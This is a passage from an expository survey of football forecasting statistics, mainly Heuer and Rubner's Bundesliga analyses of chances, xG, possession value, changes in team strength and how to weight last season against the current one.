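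The best statistic also depends on how many matches a team has played. In Heuer's figures, the random variance in one match is 8.0 times the informative variance for goals, 5.0 times for chances, 2.3 times for passes and 0.8 times for packing. After five matches, and with the strength of opponents allowed for, these ratios imply correlations with strength of about 0.62 for goals, 0.71 for chances, 0.73 for passes and 0.89 for packing. Early in the season, pass counts may therefore be as useful as chances. Later, pass counts fall behind because their correlation cannot rise above 0.88, however many matches are played.

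### Explaining a result and predicting the next one

Although the impect rate concentrates on passes that threaten the goal, it is much worse than packing at predicting results. It is much better at explaining a result after the match. When Germany beat Brazil 7–1 at the 2014 World Cup, Brazil had more possession, corners and shots on target, but Germany had the higher impect rate, 84 to 53.

Heuer compared each match with what the two teams' records would predict. A team that beat its expected goal difference had usually also beaten its expected impect rate (a correlation of 0.58) and its expected chances (0.52). There was no such relation for packing (−0.02). A team's packing rate hardly changes from match to match, so it is a good measure of strength but cannot explain an unusual result.

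The correlation for chances is close to what we would expect if converting them were pure luck. If each chance becomes a goal with probability p, regardless of the team, the correlation between unexpected chances and unexpected goals should be √p. With p = 0.25 this is 0.50, and Heuer measured 0.52. This is further evidence that teams differ mainly in the chances they create and allow, and very little in how often those chances become goals.

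### Journalists' judgement and expected goals

Counts of chances for goals depend on a journalist's opinion, but Heuer and Rubner argue that they could not predict so well if the subjective part were large. This is true of random mistakes, which add noise and can only weaken the correlation. Heuer also estimated the size of the mistakes. Ordinary luck and changes of form left a variance of about 1.3 in the counts unexplained, which could come from journalists giving a team one chance too many or too few in a match.

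Journalists who count chances might be biased towards famous clubs. If they are quicker to see a chance when Bayern attack, the count partly measures Bayern's reputation. Reputation predicts results, so this bias would make chance counts look like a better measure of strength than they are.

An expected goals (xG) model uses thousands of past shots to estimate the probability that a new shot will be scored. The model in *Expected goals in football* (Mead, O'Hare and McMenemy, 2023) starts with the distance and angle to the goal, the body part used, and whether the shot follows a counter-attack, free kick or penalty. A team's xG for a match is the sum of these probabilities, so a penalty worth about 0.8 and two long shots worth 0.05 each add up to 0.9.

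In Heuer's comparison, xG had a correlation of 0.88 with strength, and the chances recorded by *kicker*'s journalists had a correlation of 0.90 over the same two seasons. The xG figures came from the website Understat and weighted each shot by where the player took it, so a club's reputation should not have affected them much. Since they did nearly as well, bias towards famous clubs probably explains little of the journalists' success. Some newer xG models would be a worse check because they measure a team's reputation as well as the quality of the shot. Mead and colleagues, for example, tried features such as the team's Elo rating and the player's market value.

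Different xG models can give substantially different values to identical shots, according to *Leicester's Tale* (2026). Adding up the probabilities can also mislead when several shots come from one attack. When Orlando City played Philadelphia Union in February 2025, Orlando had four shots within four seconds, worth 0.05, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.38. They add up to 1.63 expected goals, although the attack could produce only one goal. The probability that at least one of the four goes in is 1 − 0.95 × 0.48 × 0.32 × 0.62, or 0.91.

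Counting shots seems to be less useful. In Serie A, Pitcan found that a model using shots on target forecast slightly worse than one using goals. Combining the two improved on the goals model, but the shots model added nothing to the betting odds. Shot counts give a shot on target from 30 metres the same weight as one from five, whereas *kicker*'s journalists would probably leave out the longer shot and an xG model would give it a low value.

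### Valuing whole possessions

Dangerous attacks often end without a shot, and expected goals (xG) doesn't count them. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues give an example from Real Madrid's match against Manchester City in February 2025. Rodrygo's shot from 35 yards was worth about 0.03 xG. Moments later, a cross into the six-yard box narrowly missed several Madrid players and added no xG.

Possession-value models are meant to fix this by estimating how likely a team is to score from any situation. *Revisiting Expected Possession Value in Football* (2025) distinguishes models such as expected threat, which use only records of on-ball actions, from expected possession value (EPV), which also uses the positions of all the players, recorded several times per second.

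Hirnschall and Bajons (2025), in *The path to a goal*, tested a simple measure of this kind on the 2017/18 Premier League season. They valued each shot by its xG and every other action by the threat from its position on the pitch, then added up the values for each team in each match. This total correlated more strongly with the team's goals in its next match than either goals or xG did. However, they tested only one season, and the measure leaves out defence. Manchester United finished second that season, despite ranking fifth in goals scored and sixth in xG, because they conceded only 28 goals.

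Pipping-Gamón and colleagues created a measure called xG+ by multiplying the probability that a team shoots within the next second by the probability that the shot would be scored. They used it to estimate each team's attack and defence, then predicted the goals in matches left out of the estimates. The mean squared error was 2.84 for xG+ and 2.90 for ordinary xG, and xG+ was better on about 70 of 114 match days.

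This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues predicted each match day from all the others, including later ones, so the test does not show how well the method forecasts. The errors are also strangely large, because goals per team have a variance of less than 2, and predicting the league average every time should therefore give an error below 2. When they repeated the analysis on smaller samples, ordinary xG improved at least as much as xG+ once they counted each possession only once. Part of the gain may come from avoiding double counting, as in the Orlando example, and have little to do with near misses.

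Forcher, Forcher and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Bundesliga match analysis*, compared xG and EPV on recent Bundesliga seasons. Their EPV model estimates the probability of a goal within the next ten seconds from 38 features, such as the pressure from defenders and the passing options. To predict the score before each match, they used each team's last three matches and league position, and the venue. EPV predicted best, with an RPS of 0.194, against 0.199 for xG and 0.202 for a simple Elo rating. When the models could use data from the match itself, xG did better, with 0.148 against 0.191 for EPV. In Heuer's data, likewise, the impect rate explained results better than packing but predicted them worse.

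EPV's lead over xG in pre-match prediction is small. The scores of 0.194 for EPV and 0.199 for xG come from different learning algorithms, and xG scored 0.197 with the algorithm used for EPV. The test set contained only about 100 matches, and the EPV model picked the right result in roughly three more of them than the xG model. The EPV model also had extra information about how well the opponents win the ball back, which may explain part of its lead.

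Using only the last three matches probably also favours EPV. Every possession contributes to EPV, but a team takes only about a dozen shots in a match, so xG needs more matches for luck to average out. Using the whole season so far might narrow the gap, just as chances become a better guide to strength than passes in Heuer's figures when there are more matches.

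## How team strength changes within and between seasons

A forecaster can judge a team by its last three matches or by its whole season so far. The longer record is less affected by luck, but it is the better guide only if the team's strength has stayed about the same. The variance formula assumes that it has, although strength can change when clubs lose players to injury, trade others in January or sack their coaches.

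Heuer and Rubner consider two extreme possibilities. In the first, a team's strength follows a random walk. It moves up or down a little each week and the changes add up, so a team's strength in May is usually closer to its strength in April than to its strength in August. In the second, each team's strength fluctuates temporarily around a level that is fixed for the season, so August results are as useful as April results for predicting May.

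Many statistical models assume that team strength follows a random walk, changing by a random amount from one period to the next. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) describes models in which each team's attack and defence change this way from season to season or from week to week, and lists transfers, injuries and mid-season coaching changes as reasons.

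### Quarters of a season

Heuer and Rubner tested the two possibilities on Bundesliga results from 1965/66 to 2007/08. They split each season into quarters of 9, 8, 9 and 8 matches and correlated the teams' goal differences in different quarters. If strength follows a random walk, the first quarter should correlate most strongly with the second and least with the fourth. They also worked backwards from the last quarter to reduce the error.

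The correlation did not depend on how far apart the quarters of the season were. It was slightly higher between the first and fourth quarters than between the first and second, but the difference was within the error. This fits the idea that a team's strength stays fixed during a season.

The test can rule out a fast drift in team strength but not a slow one. We can describe the speed of drift by its memory, the number of matches after which the correlation between a team's strength now and its strength later falls to 37%. The first and last quarters of the season are about 25 matches apart, and neighbouring quarters about 8. With a memory of 34 matches, the correlation between the first and last quarters would be 39% lower than between neighbours, which Heuer and Rubner could hardly have missed. With a memory of 240 matches, or seven seasons, it would be only 7% lower. The variance formula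 gives a correlation of about 0.38 between quarters, so it would fall only to about 0.35, a difference the error could easily hide. Heuer and Rubner acknowledge that they cannot exclude a small drift.

### One match against another

Heuer and colleagues looked for changes on a finer scale by comparing single matches. They removed home advantage, multiplied a team's goal difference in one match by its goal difference *t* match days later, and averaged the products over all teams and seasons. The averages for different values of *t* form an autocorrelation function.

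Suppose team *i* plays team *j* and later team *k*. Luck in one match is unrelated to luck in the other, so it drops out of the average. What remains is the average of

(S_i − S_j) × (S_i − S_k) = S_i² − S_i S_k − S_i S_j + S_j S_k

The strengths of different teams are almost unrelated, so the last three terms average roughly zero. The first term averages σ², the informative variance. The function therefore has the same value for every *t* if strength is constant, and declines as *t* grows if strength drifts.

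The exception is *t* = 17, when a Bundesliga team meets the same opponent again. Then *j* and *k* are the same team, so the product is (S_i − S_j)², which averages 2σ². This point has to be omitted because it would produce a spike unrelated to changes in strength.

In the Bundesliga seasons from 1987/88 to 2007/08, the function was flat at about 0.22, except at *t* = 17, where it was about twice as high. The flat level agrees with the informative variance of 0.215 that Heuer and Rubner found from the spread of goal differences.

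The result holds outside Germany too. Fischer and Heuer (2024), in *Match predictions in soccer*, analysed more than 14,000 matches from the top divisions of Germany, England, Spain, Italy and France between 2014/15 and 2021/22. They left out pairs of matches against the same opponent and again found no significant decline during the season. They concluded that the order of a season's matches hardly matters for forecasting, and that giving the latest matches extra weight does not significantly improve predictions.

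### Short spells of good and bad form

Goals are too noisy to reveal small changes in strength, so Heuer calculated the autocorrelation function from chances for goals over the 16 Bundesliga seasons from 2001/02 to 2016/17. With the value for distant matches set to 1, the function was close to

1 + 0.16 × e^(−t/4)

This gives 1.12 for consecutive matches, 1.06 for matches four apart and 1.02 for matches eight apart. A team's strength in one match is therefore slightly closer to its strength a week later than to its strength two months later.

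The 1 in the formula comes from season-long differences between teams, and the 0.16 from temporary deviations. These deviations have a variance of 0.058 and a standard deviation of 0.24 goals per match, so a team is within 0.24 goals of its usual level about two thirds of the time. The deviations have a memory of 4 match days, although values from 3 to 6 fit about equally well.

In Heuer's model, a team keeps a fixed fraction of its deviation from its usual level on each match day and adds a new random change. With a memory of 4 match days, that fraction is e^(−1/4), or 78%. The new changes must have a standard deviation of 0.15 to keep the variance of the deviations at 0.058. A team that is 0.24 goals above its usual level today will on average be 0.19 above it in the next match, 0.09 after four matches and 0.03 after eight.

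In earlier work, Heuer and Rubner estimated that these fluctuations had an amplitude of 0.17 and a memory of about 7 matches. This amplitude differs from the later one, but in both cases the variance of the fluctuations is about a sixth or a seventh of the informative variance. The informative variance was 0.21 in the earlier work and 0.34 in the later work. The length of the memory is less certain, since 7 matches is outside Heuer's range of 3 to 6.

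The fluctuations largely cancel out over half a season. Using Heuer's values, they change a team's goal difference over 17 matches by about 2.5 goals, while luck changes it by about 7. This explains why comparisons between quarters and halves of a season did not detect them.

Heuer found no sign of form that changes completely from one match to the next. Luck and slower changes in team strength together accounted for all the unexplained variance in goal difference. Heuer's explanation is that injuries and psychological troubles usually last longer than a week.

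A different test casts some doubt on the size of the fluctuations. Heuer and colleagues reasoned that a team playing above its usual level should do better than expected in both halves of a match, whereas luck in the first half is unrelated to luck in the second. They multiplied the goal differences of the two halves, adjusting for 55% of goals coming in the second half, and subtracted the part that the teams' strengths explain. The remaining variance was −0.04, with an error of 0.06, so it was within the error of zero.

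Fluctuations as large as Heuer's should have produced about +0.11, because both teams' strengths fluctuate. This is more than two standard errors above the measured result. But matches tend to be drawn more often than the simple Poisson model implies, so a team that is behind at half-time may do better afterwards. Heuer and colleagues suggest that this made their result negative, and it could also have hidden real changes in form. The fluctuations probably exist, but 0.24 may overestimate their size.

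### Winning and losing streaks

Bundesliga teams that have won several matches in a row are more likely than average to win the next one, and the probability rises with the length of the run. Teams on long runs tend to be strong and would win often anyway, so this pattern does not show that winning one match helps a team win the next.

In a hypothetical league where half the teams win 60% of their matches, half win 20%, and no result affects the next, a team chosen at random wins 40% of the time. The chance of winning four matches in a row is 0.6⁴, or 13%, for a strong team and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, for a weak one. A team that has just won four in a row therefore has a 98.8% chance of being strong and a 59.5% chance of winning its next match. The increase from 40% comes entirely from the evidence that the team is strong, since winning one match does not make a team more likely to win the next.

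In basketball, *From streaks to synergies* (2026) found that winning and losing streaks of up to four games were about as common over six NBA seasons as they would be by chance.

Heuer and Rubner avoided the selection problem by comparing teams with themselves. They found every run of two or four straight wins or defeats with an equal number of home and away matches, then measured how often the same teams won one or two matches later, three or four matches later, and so on. They calculated each group's normal win rate from games in the same season that were more than eight matches before or after the run. A real winning streak would temporarily raise the win rate above that level.

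After two wins there was no effect, and after four wins teams did slightly worse than normal, especially away from home. Defeats had a clearer effect. After two defeats, the probability of winning was a little lower than usual for about eight matches. After four, it was about 30% below normal for the next two matches, and teams took about six matches to recover. A team that normally wins 25% of its matches would win about 17% after a 30% drop.

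Ordinary fluctuations in form are probably too small to explain this. With Heuer's values, a team that has lost four matches in a row would be expected to be only about 0.07 goals per match below its usual level, which lowers its probability of winning by one or two percentage points. Heuer and Rubner suggest psychological causes or lasting problems such as serious injuries.

As a check, Heuer and Rubner shuffled the order of each team's matches within a season, and the effects disappeared. They put the probability that the dip after four wins was due to chance at less than 1 in 1,000. This is probably too low, because they tried several comparisons and the 374 winning runs in the data were not all independent. A run of six wins, for example, contains several overlapping runs of four. The dip after wins was unexpected and deserves less trust than the one after defeats. An earlier study of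 the Premier League by Dobson and Goddard, which relied on simulations, found that runs of results tend to end sooner than expected by chance. This agrees with the dip after wins but not with the one after defeats.

The effect matters little for forecasting because long runs are rare. Each Bundesliga season has fewer than ten runs of four defeats, and most of them are due to bad luck.

### The summer break

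Heuer and Rubner also compared quarters from neighbouring seasons. The correlation dropped significantly over the summer and then stayed flat again through all four quarters of the next season. Strength therefore changes mainly between May and August, when clubs rebuild their squads.

New players are a more likely cause of changes in team strength between seasons than new coaches. Heuer and colleagues found no measurable effect on results from changing the coach between seasons or dismissing one during the season. Shelopugin and Sirotkin include an abrupt summer change in team strength in their rating model, and they estimate that it is about twice as large for second divisions, where squads change more.

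Part of the drop may come from relegation rather than from changes in team strength. Relegated teams do not appear in the next season, so a comparison between seasons covers only 15 or 16 of the 18 teams. Without some of the weakest teams, the rest are closer in strength, so luck accounts for more of the differences in their results and the correlation falls.

Lopez and colleagues used betting odds to estimate team strength in North American leagues. They found that strength moves back towards the league average between seasons, and that in some leagues (basketball, ice hockey and American football) it also does so during the season. Because these estimates reflect bettors' opinions, they may change more than the teams do.

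### Five years and twenty years

Heuer and Rubner then compared seasons further apart. They correlated goal differences over half-seasons, so that the comparison within one season used the same number of matches as the others. For seasons *n* years apart, the correlation was close to

c(n) = 0.22 × e^(−n/1.7) + 0.34 × e^(−n/27)

The first term shrinks to 37% of its size in 1.7 years and the second in 27 years. The value for *n* = 0 comes from comparing the two halves of the same season. Luck lowers all the correlations by roughly the same factor, so dividing them by the value for *n* = 0 estimates the correlation in strength itself.

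| Years apart | Fast part | Slow part | Correlation of goal differences | Estimated correlation of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The fast part makes up about 40% of the total and has almost vanished after five years. It probably reflects a club's current players. The slow part, the other 60%, takes 19 years to fall by half, which is far longer than a player or coach usually stays. Heuer and Rubner attribute it to basic conditions such as a club's finances. Of the 18 clubs in the Bundesliga in 1965/66, 11 were also in the league in 2007/08.

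The figure of 27 years is rough because the data cover 43 years, and only three pairs of seasons are 40 years apart. Heuer and Rubner chose two exponential terms because that was perhaps the simplest formula with a fast and a slow decline, so the data do not prove that exactly two processes are at work. The correlations include only clubs that were in the Bundesliga in both seasons. Leaving out clubs that collapsed and never returned may make strength look more permanent than it is.

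### Removing luck from the correlations

Luck makes any two records of a team agree less than its true strengths do. Heuer and Rubner calculate how much, using the informative share of each record, which is its informative variance divided by its total variance. If *r* is the correlation between the true strengths, and A and B are the informative shares of the two records, then

measured correlation = r × √A × √B

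They applied this first to the two halves of a season. After 17 matches the informative share is 0.76 for chances for goals and 0.55 for goal difference, and first-half chances have a correlation of 0.65 with second-half goal difference. Therefore

r = 0.65 / (0.87 × 0.74) = 1.01

or 1.00 in Heuer and Rubner's calculation with less rounding. Luck alone explains why the two halves of a season do not agree perfectly.

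This estimate is not precise enough to rule out a slow drift. If the measured correlation has an error of about 0.035, like the correlation between goal differences, the error of *r* is about 0.05. A steady drift that lowered the correlation of strength to 0.87 over a year would lower it to 0.93 between the halves of a season, which is less than one and a half times that error below the estimate of 1.00. The sudden drop over the summer is better evidence that most of the change happens between seasons.

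The measured correlation between last season's chances and this season's second-half goal difference is 0.56. The informative variance of last season's chances is 2.32, and the random variance in one match is 14.1. Heuer and Rubner divide the random variance by 17 matches, which gives A = 0.74 and r = 0.88. A similar comparison using chances in the first half of this season gives r = 0.86. They use the average, 0.87, as the correlation of strength between two seasons.

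The choice of 17 matches is questionable, because Heuer and Rubner state in their 2014 paper that the previous season's record covers all its matches, and a season has 34. Luck affects a longer record less, so it can explain less of the disagreement between the seasons, and changes in strength must explain more. With 34 matches, A rises to 0.85, and the two estimates fall from 0.88 to 0.82 and from 0.86 to 0.80.

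The lower values seem more likely. The formula for longer intervals, which is based on goals instead of chances, gives 0.80 after one year. That figure may be slightly too low because the formula leaves out relegated and promoted teams.

A team's strength typically changes by 0.23 goals per match from one season to the next if *r* is 0.87, and by 0.27 if *r* is 0.82. Over 34 matches, that is about 8 or 9 goals. In both cases, a very strong team will probably be somewhat weaker next season, even if luck played no part in its record.

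To predict from last season's chances, a forecaster needs only the correlation between those chances and this season's strength. This is 0.56 / 0.74, or 0.76, whether the record covers 17 matches or 34. A forecaster who combined *r* = 0.87 with the smaller amount of luck in 34 matches would be mixing the two calculations, and would get 0.80 and give last season too much weight.

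## Combining last season with the matches played so far

Last season's record covers a full 34 matches, so luck has largely averaged out, but the team has changed over the summer. This season's record describes the present team, but in September it covers only a few matches. A forecaster should use both and rely more on this season's record as it grows. Heuer and Rubner worked out how much each record adds to the forecast and how large the remaining error is.

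### The two-season regression

Heuer and Rubner used chances for goals to predict each Bundesliga team's goal difference in the second half of the season. Their data covered the 16 seasons up to 2010/11. With all figures per match, the regression has three variables:

- X is the team's chances minus its opponents' chances last season.
- Y is the same difference over N matches from the first half of this season.
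- Z is the team's goal difference in the second half of this season.

The forecast is Z = aX + bY. A regression finds the weights a and b that minimize the average squared error. Heuer and Rubner ran it separately for different numbers of matches N, averaging each time over many random selections of N matches from the first half of the season. "Eight matches" therefore means any eight from that half, not necessarily the first eight. This uses the data better, and it does little harm because a team's strength barely changes during a season.

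### Deriving the error

A forecast from Y alone leaves a share 1 − r_YZ² of the variance of Z unexplained, where r_YZ is the correlation between Y and Z. Adding X helps only if X contains something that Y does not. To measure this, subtract from X the part that Y predicts, do the same with Z, and correlate the two remainders. The result is the partial correlation:

p = (r_XZ − r_XY × r_YZ) / (√(1 − r_XY²) × √(1 − r_YZ²))

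Neither remainder has any correlation with Y, so predicting one from the other is an ordinary one-variable regression. It removes a further share p² of the variance that Y left over:

error variance = variance of Z × (1 − r_YZ²) × (1 − p²)

Part of this error is luck in the second half of the season, which has a variance of 2.95/17, or 0.17, whatever the forecaster knows. Heuer and Rubner subtract this variance to get the error in the estimate of the team's strength S. Replacing Z with S in the same formula gives that error directly.

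After N matches, the informative share of the current chances is s = N/(N + d), where d = 5.3 is the ratio of random to informative variance for chances. Combining X and Y then requires three correlations. The correlation between Y and S is √s. The correlation between X and S is a constant, c = 0.76, from the end of the previous section. The correlation between X and Y is c√s, because Y is S plus luck unrelated to last season.

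Putting these into the partial correlation gives p² = c²(1 − s)/(1 − c²s), and therefore

error variance = σ² × (1 − s)(1 − c²) / (1 − c²s)

where σ² is the informative variance of goal difference, 0.21 in these seasons. The whole calculation depends on only two constants, c for last season and d for this one.

After eight matches, for example, s is 8/13.3, or 0.60, and c² is 0.58. The numerator is 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.17 and the denominator is 1 − 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.65. Their ratio is 0.26, so the error variance is 0.21 × 0.26 = 0.054. The typical error is the square root of this, 0.23 goals per match. Setting c to zero gives the error when last season is ignored.

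| Matches played this season | Error without last season | Error with last season |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 17 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The errors Heuer and Rubner measured in their regressions agree closely with the formula, which supports its assumption that team strength is the same in both halves of a season.

Last season's record helps most in August, but it is still useful at Christmas. After 17 matches, it explains about a quarter of the variance in team strength that this season's chances leave unexplained. Forecasts improve less, because luck in later results obscures most of the benefit. Before the first match, last season's chances reduce the typical error in predicting a team's goal difference over the second half of the season from 10.5 goals to 8.7. After 17 matches, they reduce it only from 8.0 to 7.8.

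### What last season is worth in matches

The formula becomes simpler if N/(N + d) replaces s and the terms are rearranged:

error variance = σ² / (1 + c²/(1 − c²) + N/d)

The denominator is a sum of pieces of information. The 1 stands for the league average, which a forecaster knows without seeing any match. N/d stands for the current season and grows by 1/5.3 with each match. The middle term stands for last season and has a value of 1.37. Multiplying it by d expresses it in matches, so last season is worth

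d × c²/(1 − c²) = 5.3 × 1.37 ≈ 7 matches of the current season.

A forecaster can treat last season as about 7 extra matches and the league average as another 5.3 drawn matches, just as 14 drawn matches are added to a team's goal record. After about 13 matches, the current season carries more than half of the total weight.

Last season's 34 matches give only as much information as 7 matches from this season, partly because of luck in last season's record but mainly because teams' strengths change over the summer. No amount of data about last season can remove the uncertainty this change creates. Even knowing last season's strengths exactly would give a forecaster only as much information as about 11 matches from this season if the correlation of strength between seasons is 0.82, or about 17 if it is 0.87.

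A forecaster who has only goals should rely on last season for longer. For goals, d is 11.1, so each new match gives less information about the present team, but over 34 matches goals are fairly reliable too. With the same correlation of 0.82, last season's goals give as much information as about 11 matches of current goals.

These are averages over all teams. A club's past results are less useful if it has rebuilt its squad or changed greatly in some other way. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) describes a model that gave Chelsea a low probability of winning the Premier League at the start of 2016/17, mainly because of their bad results the season before. Chelsea had hired Antonio Conte as manager in July, and they won the title. The model had no information about summer transfers or new managers.

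### Why the weights meet only after 12 matches

Heuer and Rubner list the weights for forecasting the total goal difference over the 17 matches in the second half of the season. A weight of 3.71 means that one extra chance per match last season adds 3.71 goals to the forecast. The table compares these weights with those that the formula implies when c = 0.76.

| Matches played | Last season, fitted | This season, fitted | Last season, formula | This season, formula |
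|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.82 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 1.70 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 1.86 | 2.77 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The fitted weights become equal after about 12 matches, and Heuer and Rubner conclude that the two seasons are then about equally informative. This is later than the 7 matches calculated above, partly because a weight reflects how reliable a record is but also converts chances into goals, at a rate that differs between the seasons.

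A team that is one goal per match better than average this season creates about 3.6 more chances per match than its opponents. Last season it created on average only 2.7 more, because some of its present strength is new. One extra chance per match therefore corresponds to 1/2.7 goals of present strength if it comes from last season's data, and 1/3.6 if it comes from this season's. For the same amount of information, the weight on last season must be about 1.3 times as large, which moves the crossing point from 7.3 matches to 9.5.

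Suppose a team had one more chance per match than its opponents last season and has had two more per match over eight matches this season. These correspond to strengths of 0.36 and 0.56 goals per match. Weighting them by 7.3 and 8 matches, and adding 5.3 matches at zero for the league average, gives (7.3 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.56) / 20.6 = 0.35. Over 17 matches, that is a goal difference of +6. The fitted weights give the same answer, 2.60 × 1 + 1.70 × 2 = 6.0.

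The remaining gap between 9.5 and 12 has no obvious explanation. The regression gives last season more weight than the formula does at every stage, roughly as if c were 0.80. With that value, the formula puts the crossing point at about 12, and last season would be worth 9 or 10 matches. The regression also includes promoted teams, whose figures for last season are invented, which may have affected the weights.

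The choice of c makes little difference. If c is really 0.76 and a forecaster uses the weights for 0.80, the error in the strength estimate after eight matches rises by less than 1%.

### Bayern and Leverkusen in 2007/08

Heuer and Rubner applied the weights to the 2007/08 Bundesliga season. The table shows two forecasts for some of the teams. The first uses only the previous season's chances, and the second also uses the chances in the first 17 matches.

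| Team | Goal difference, first half | Forecast for second half, made before the season | Forecast for second half, made at halfway | Goal difference, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern Munich | +23 | +10 | +21 | +24 |
| Leverkusen | +16 | +2 | +9 | +1 |
| Schalke | +9 | +8 | +12 | +14 |
| Stuttgart | −1 | +9 | +5 | +1 |
| Wolfsburg | 0 | −4 | −5 | +12 |
| Karlsruhe (promoted) | −2 | −8 | −6 | −13 |
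| Rostock (promoted) | −10 | −8 | −11 | −12 |
| Duisburg (promoted) | −12 | −8 | −13 | −7 |

The two forecasts are close for most teams. Bayern and Leverkusen are the main exceptions, because both played much better in the autumn than their previous season suggested.

The weights imply that Bayern had about 2.7 more chances per match than their opponents in 2006/07 and about 5.8 more in the autumn of 2007. The 2006/07 season contributes 1.86 × 2.7 ≈ 5 goals to the halfway forecast and the autumn contributes 2.77 × 5.8 ≈ 16, giving a forecast goal difference of +21. Bayern's actual goal difference was +24. Heuer and Rubner also found that a team's expected points in a half-season are 23 plus 0.61 times its expected goal difference, so the forecast corresponds to about 36 points.

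Leverkusen had a goal difference of +16 in the autumn and created about 2.9 more chances per match than their opponents. At the usual conversion rate of 24%, those extra chances are worth about 12 goals, so Leverkusen had probably been lucky in front of goal. The regression forecast a lower goal difference of +9 for the second half of the season, but the actual figure was +1, and the forecast from before the season was closer. An error of eight goals is ordinary, since luck alone moves a half-season's goal difference by about seven.

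Wolfsburg were the biggest surprise, finishing 17 goals above the halfway forecast. That is a little over twice the typical error of 7.8 goals. Among 18 teams, an error at least this large, in either direction, should happen about once every two seasons.

Across the 18 teams, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 7.0 goals for the forecasts made before the season and 6.4 for those made at halfway. Predicting a goal difference of zero for every team would have given an error of 10.1, and repeating each team's goal difference from the first half of the season would have given 6.7. One season is too little data to tell whether the halfway forecasts are better than repeating the first-half results. The weights also come partly from later seasons, which a forecaster in 2007 could not have had.

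The same estimates can predict single matches. On match day 18, Cottbus played at home to Leverkusen. The forecast goal differences for the rest of the season, which in this version also used the squads' market values, were −12 for Cottbus and +8 for Leverkusen. That is a gap of −20 goals over 17 matches, or −1.2 per match. Adding home advantage, about 0.3 goals that season, gives an expected goal difference of −0.9 for Cottbus. Leverkusen won 3–2.

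### Promoted teams

Newly promoted teams have no record for X, so Heuer and Rubner give them all the same value, chosen to make the average of X over the 18 teams zero. Because chance differences across a whole league add up to zero, this value equals the average of the relegated teams. In 2007/08 it was about −2.2 chances per match, so Karlsruhe, Rostock and Duisburg all start with a forecast of −8.

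That forecast was good for the group. Their goal differences over the whole season averaged −19 (−15, −22 and −19), against a forecast of −16 for two halves. But the method cannot distinguish a strong promoted team from a weak one. At halfway, the invented record still lowers every promoted team's forecast by 4 goals, however well the team has played. Heuer and Rubner report that adding a separate term for promoted teams improves the forecasts slightly further.

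*Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) gives promoted teams the average rating of the teams relegated the season before. Shelopugin and Sirotkin also start from the clubs that left the league, but add an offset for clubs that played no matches in the previous season. The football model in *RMCMC* (2013) draws the strengths of promoted teams from a normal distribution with its own average and spread, both estimated from the data. This seems the better approach, because promoted teams may not be as strong as the teams they replace, and the estimated spread determines how quickly their first results should change the forecast.

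There is only weak evidence that second-division results help predict how promoted clubs will perform. *Relegation, promotion and the components of scoring in water polo* (Leonelli, 2026) compares four ways of rating promoted clubs in the Italian water polo league, including one based on their lower-division results. Forecasts improved when they took into account that a club had been promoted, but adding how it had been promoted did not improve them further. The data covered only ten promotions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Leonelli also cites work on English football by Ridall and Titman (2025), who found that promoted teams are barely distinguishable before the season starts, plausibly because clubs replace much of their squad after promotion.

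A promoted team's position in the early table is a poor substitute for a record in the division. Huddersfield started the 2017/18 Premier League season well and were still high in the table after 15 weeks. By then, *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017), which estimated strength from goals and allowed for the quality of the opponents, ranked them among the weakest teams. Its rankings leave out the first five weeks because there are too few results by then to estimate the strength of new teams.

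### Forecasts made at different points in the season

If last season is about as useful for prediction as the goals from 11 matches, a model that ignores it should predict worse at first and then catch up. Van Eetvelde, Hvattum and Ley (2021), in *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator*, tested this on 15 seasons from the top five European leagues. After each match day, they predicted the remaining matches with three models. The first used only goals from the current season, the second used two years of results and gave recent matches more weight, and the third used ratings of individual players.

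The current-season model was clearly worse at the start. In most cases it came close to the other two after about 10 match days, and by match day 25 it had caught up in all of the 15 seasons except Serie A 2017/18, where it stayed behind throughout.

This fits Heuer and Rubner's results, although it does not show that last season's results become useless after 10 matches. By then their benefit is so small that it is hard to detect in a single season's scores. Heuer and Rubner found that last season's record improved their single-match forecasts about three times as much in the first 10 match days as over the whole season. The current-season model was also at a disadvantage because Van Eetvelde and colleagues did not shrink its estimates towards the league average, so after three matches it counts a lucky 4–0 win almost entirely as a sign of the team's strength.

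Simpler methods use the league table. *Predicting football tables by a maximally parsimonious model* (Haugen and Owren, 2018) compared the table after each round with the final table in eight seasons of the Norwegian top division. In most seasons, positions at about halfway explained 80% of the variance in final positions. In seven of the eight, goal difference explained the final table better than position did, typically early in the season. This agrees with the Bundesliga results. The 80% figure overstates how much anyone can predict, though, because the final table includes the points teams had already won by halfway.

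Haugen and Owren also calculated that someone who ranks 20 teams at random will misplace each team by 6.65 positions on average. The television pundit and former England player Paul Merson was off by an average of 2.8 positions per team when he predicted the 2016/17 Premier League table.

Forecasts made later in the season are more accurate. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* simulated three Premier League seasons from round 19, with an average error of 2.12 positions and 5.49 points per team. A much simpler method should predict points about as well. Shrinking each team's first-half points towards the league average and projecting the result over the remaining 19 matches should give an average error of about 5.5 points, assuming the Bundesliga variances for points.

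An even simpler method is to draw a straight line through a team's points so far and extend it to the end of the season. Jurman tested this in *Seasonal Linear Predictivity in National Football Championships* on 9,386 team records from 22 divisions in 11 countries between 1993/94 and 2017/18, without using any earlier season. With 10 rounds left, the predictions were off by an average of 4.43 points for the final total and about 1.9 places for the final position in a league of 20. Using the current table as the prediction gave an average error of about 2.0 places.

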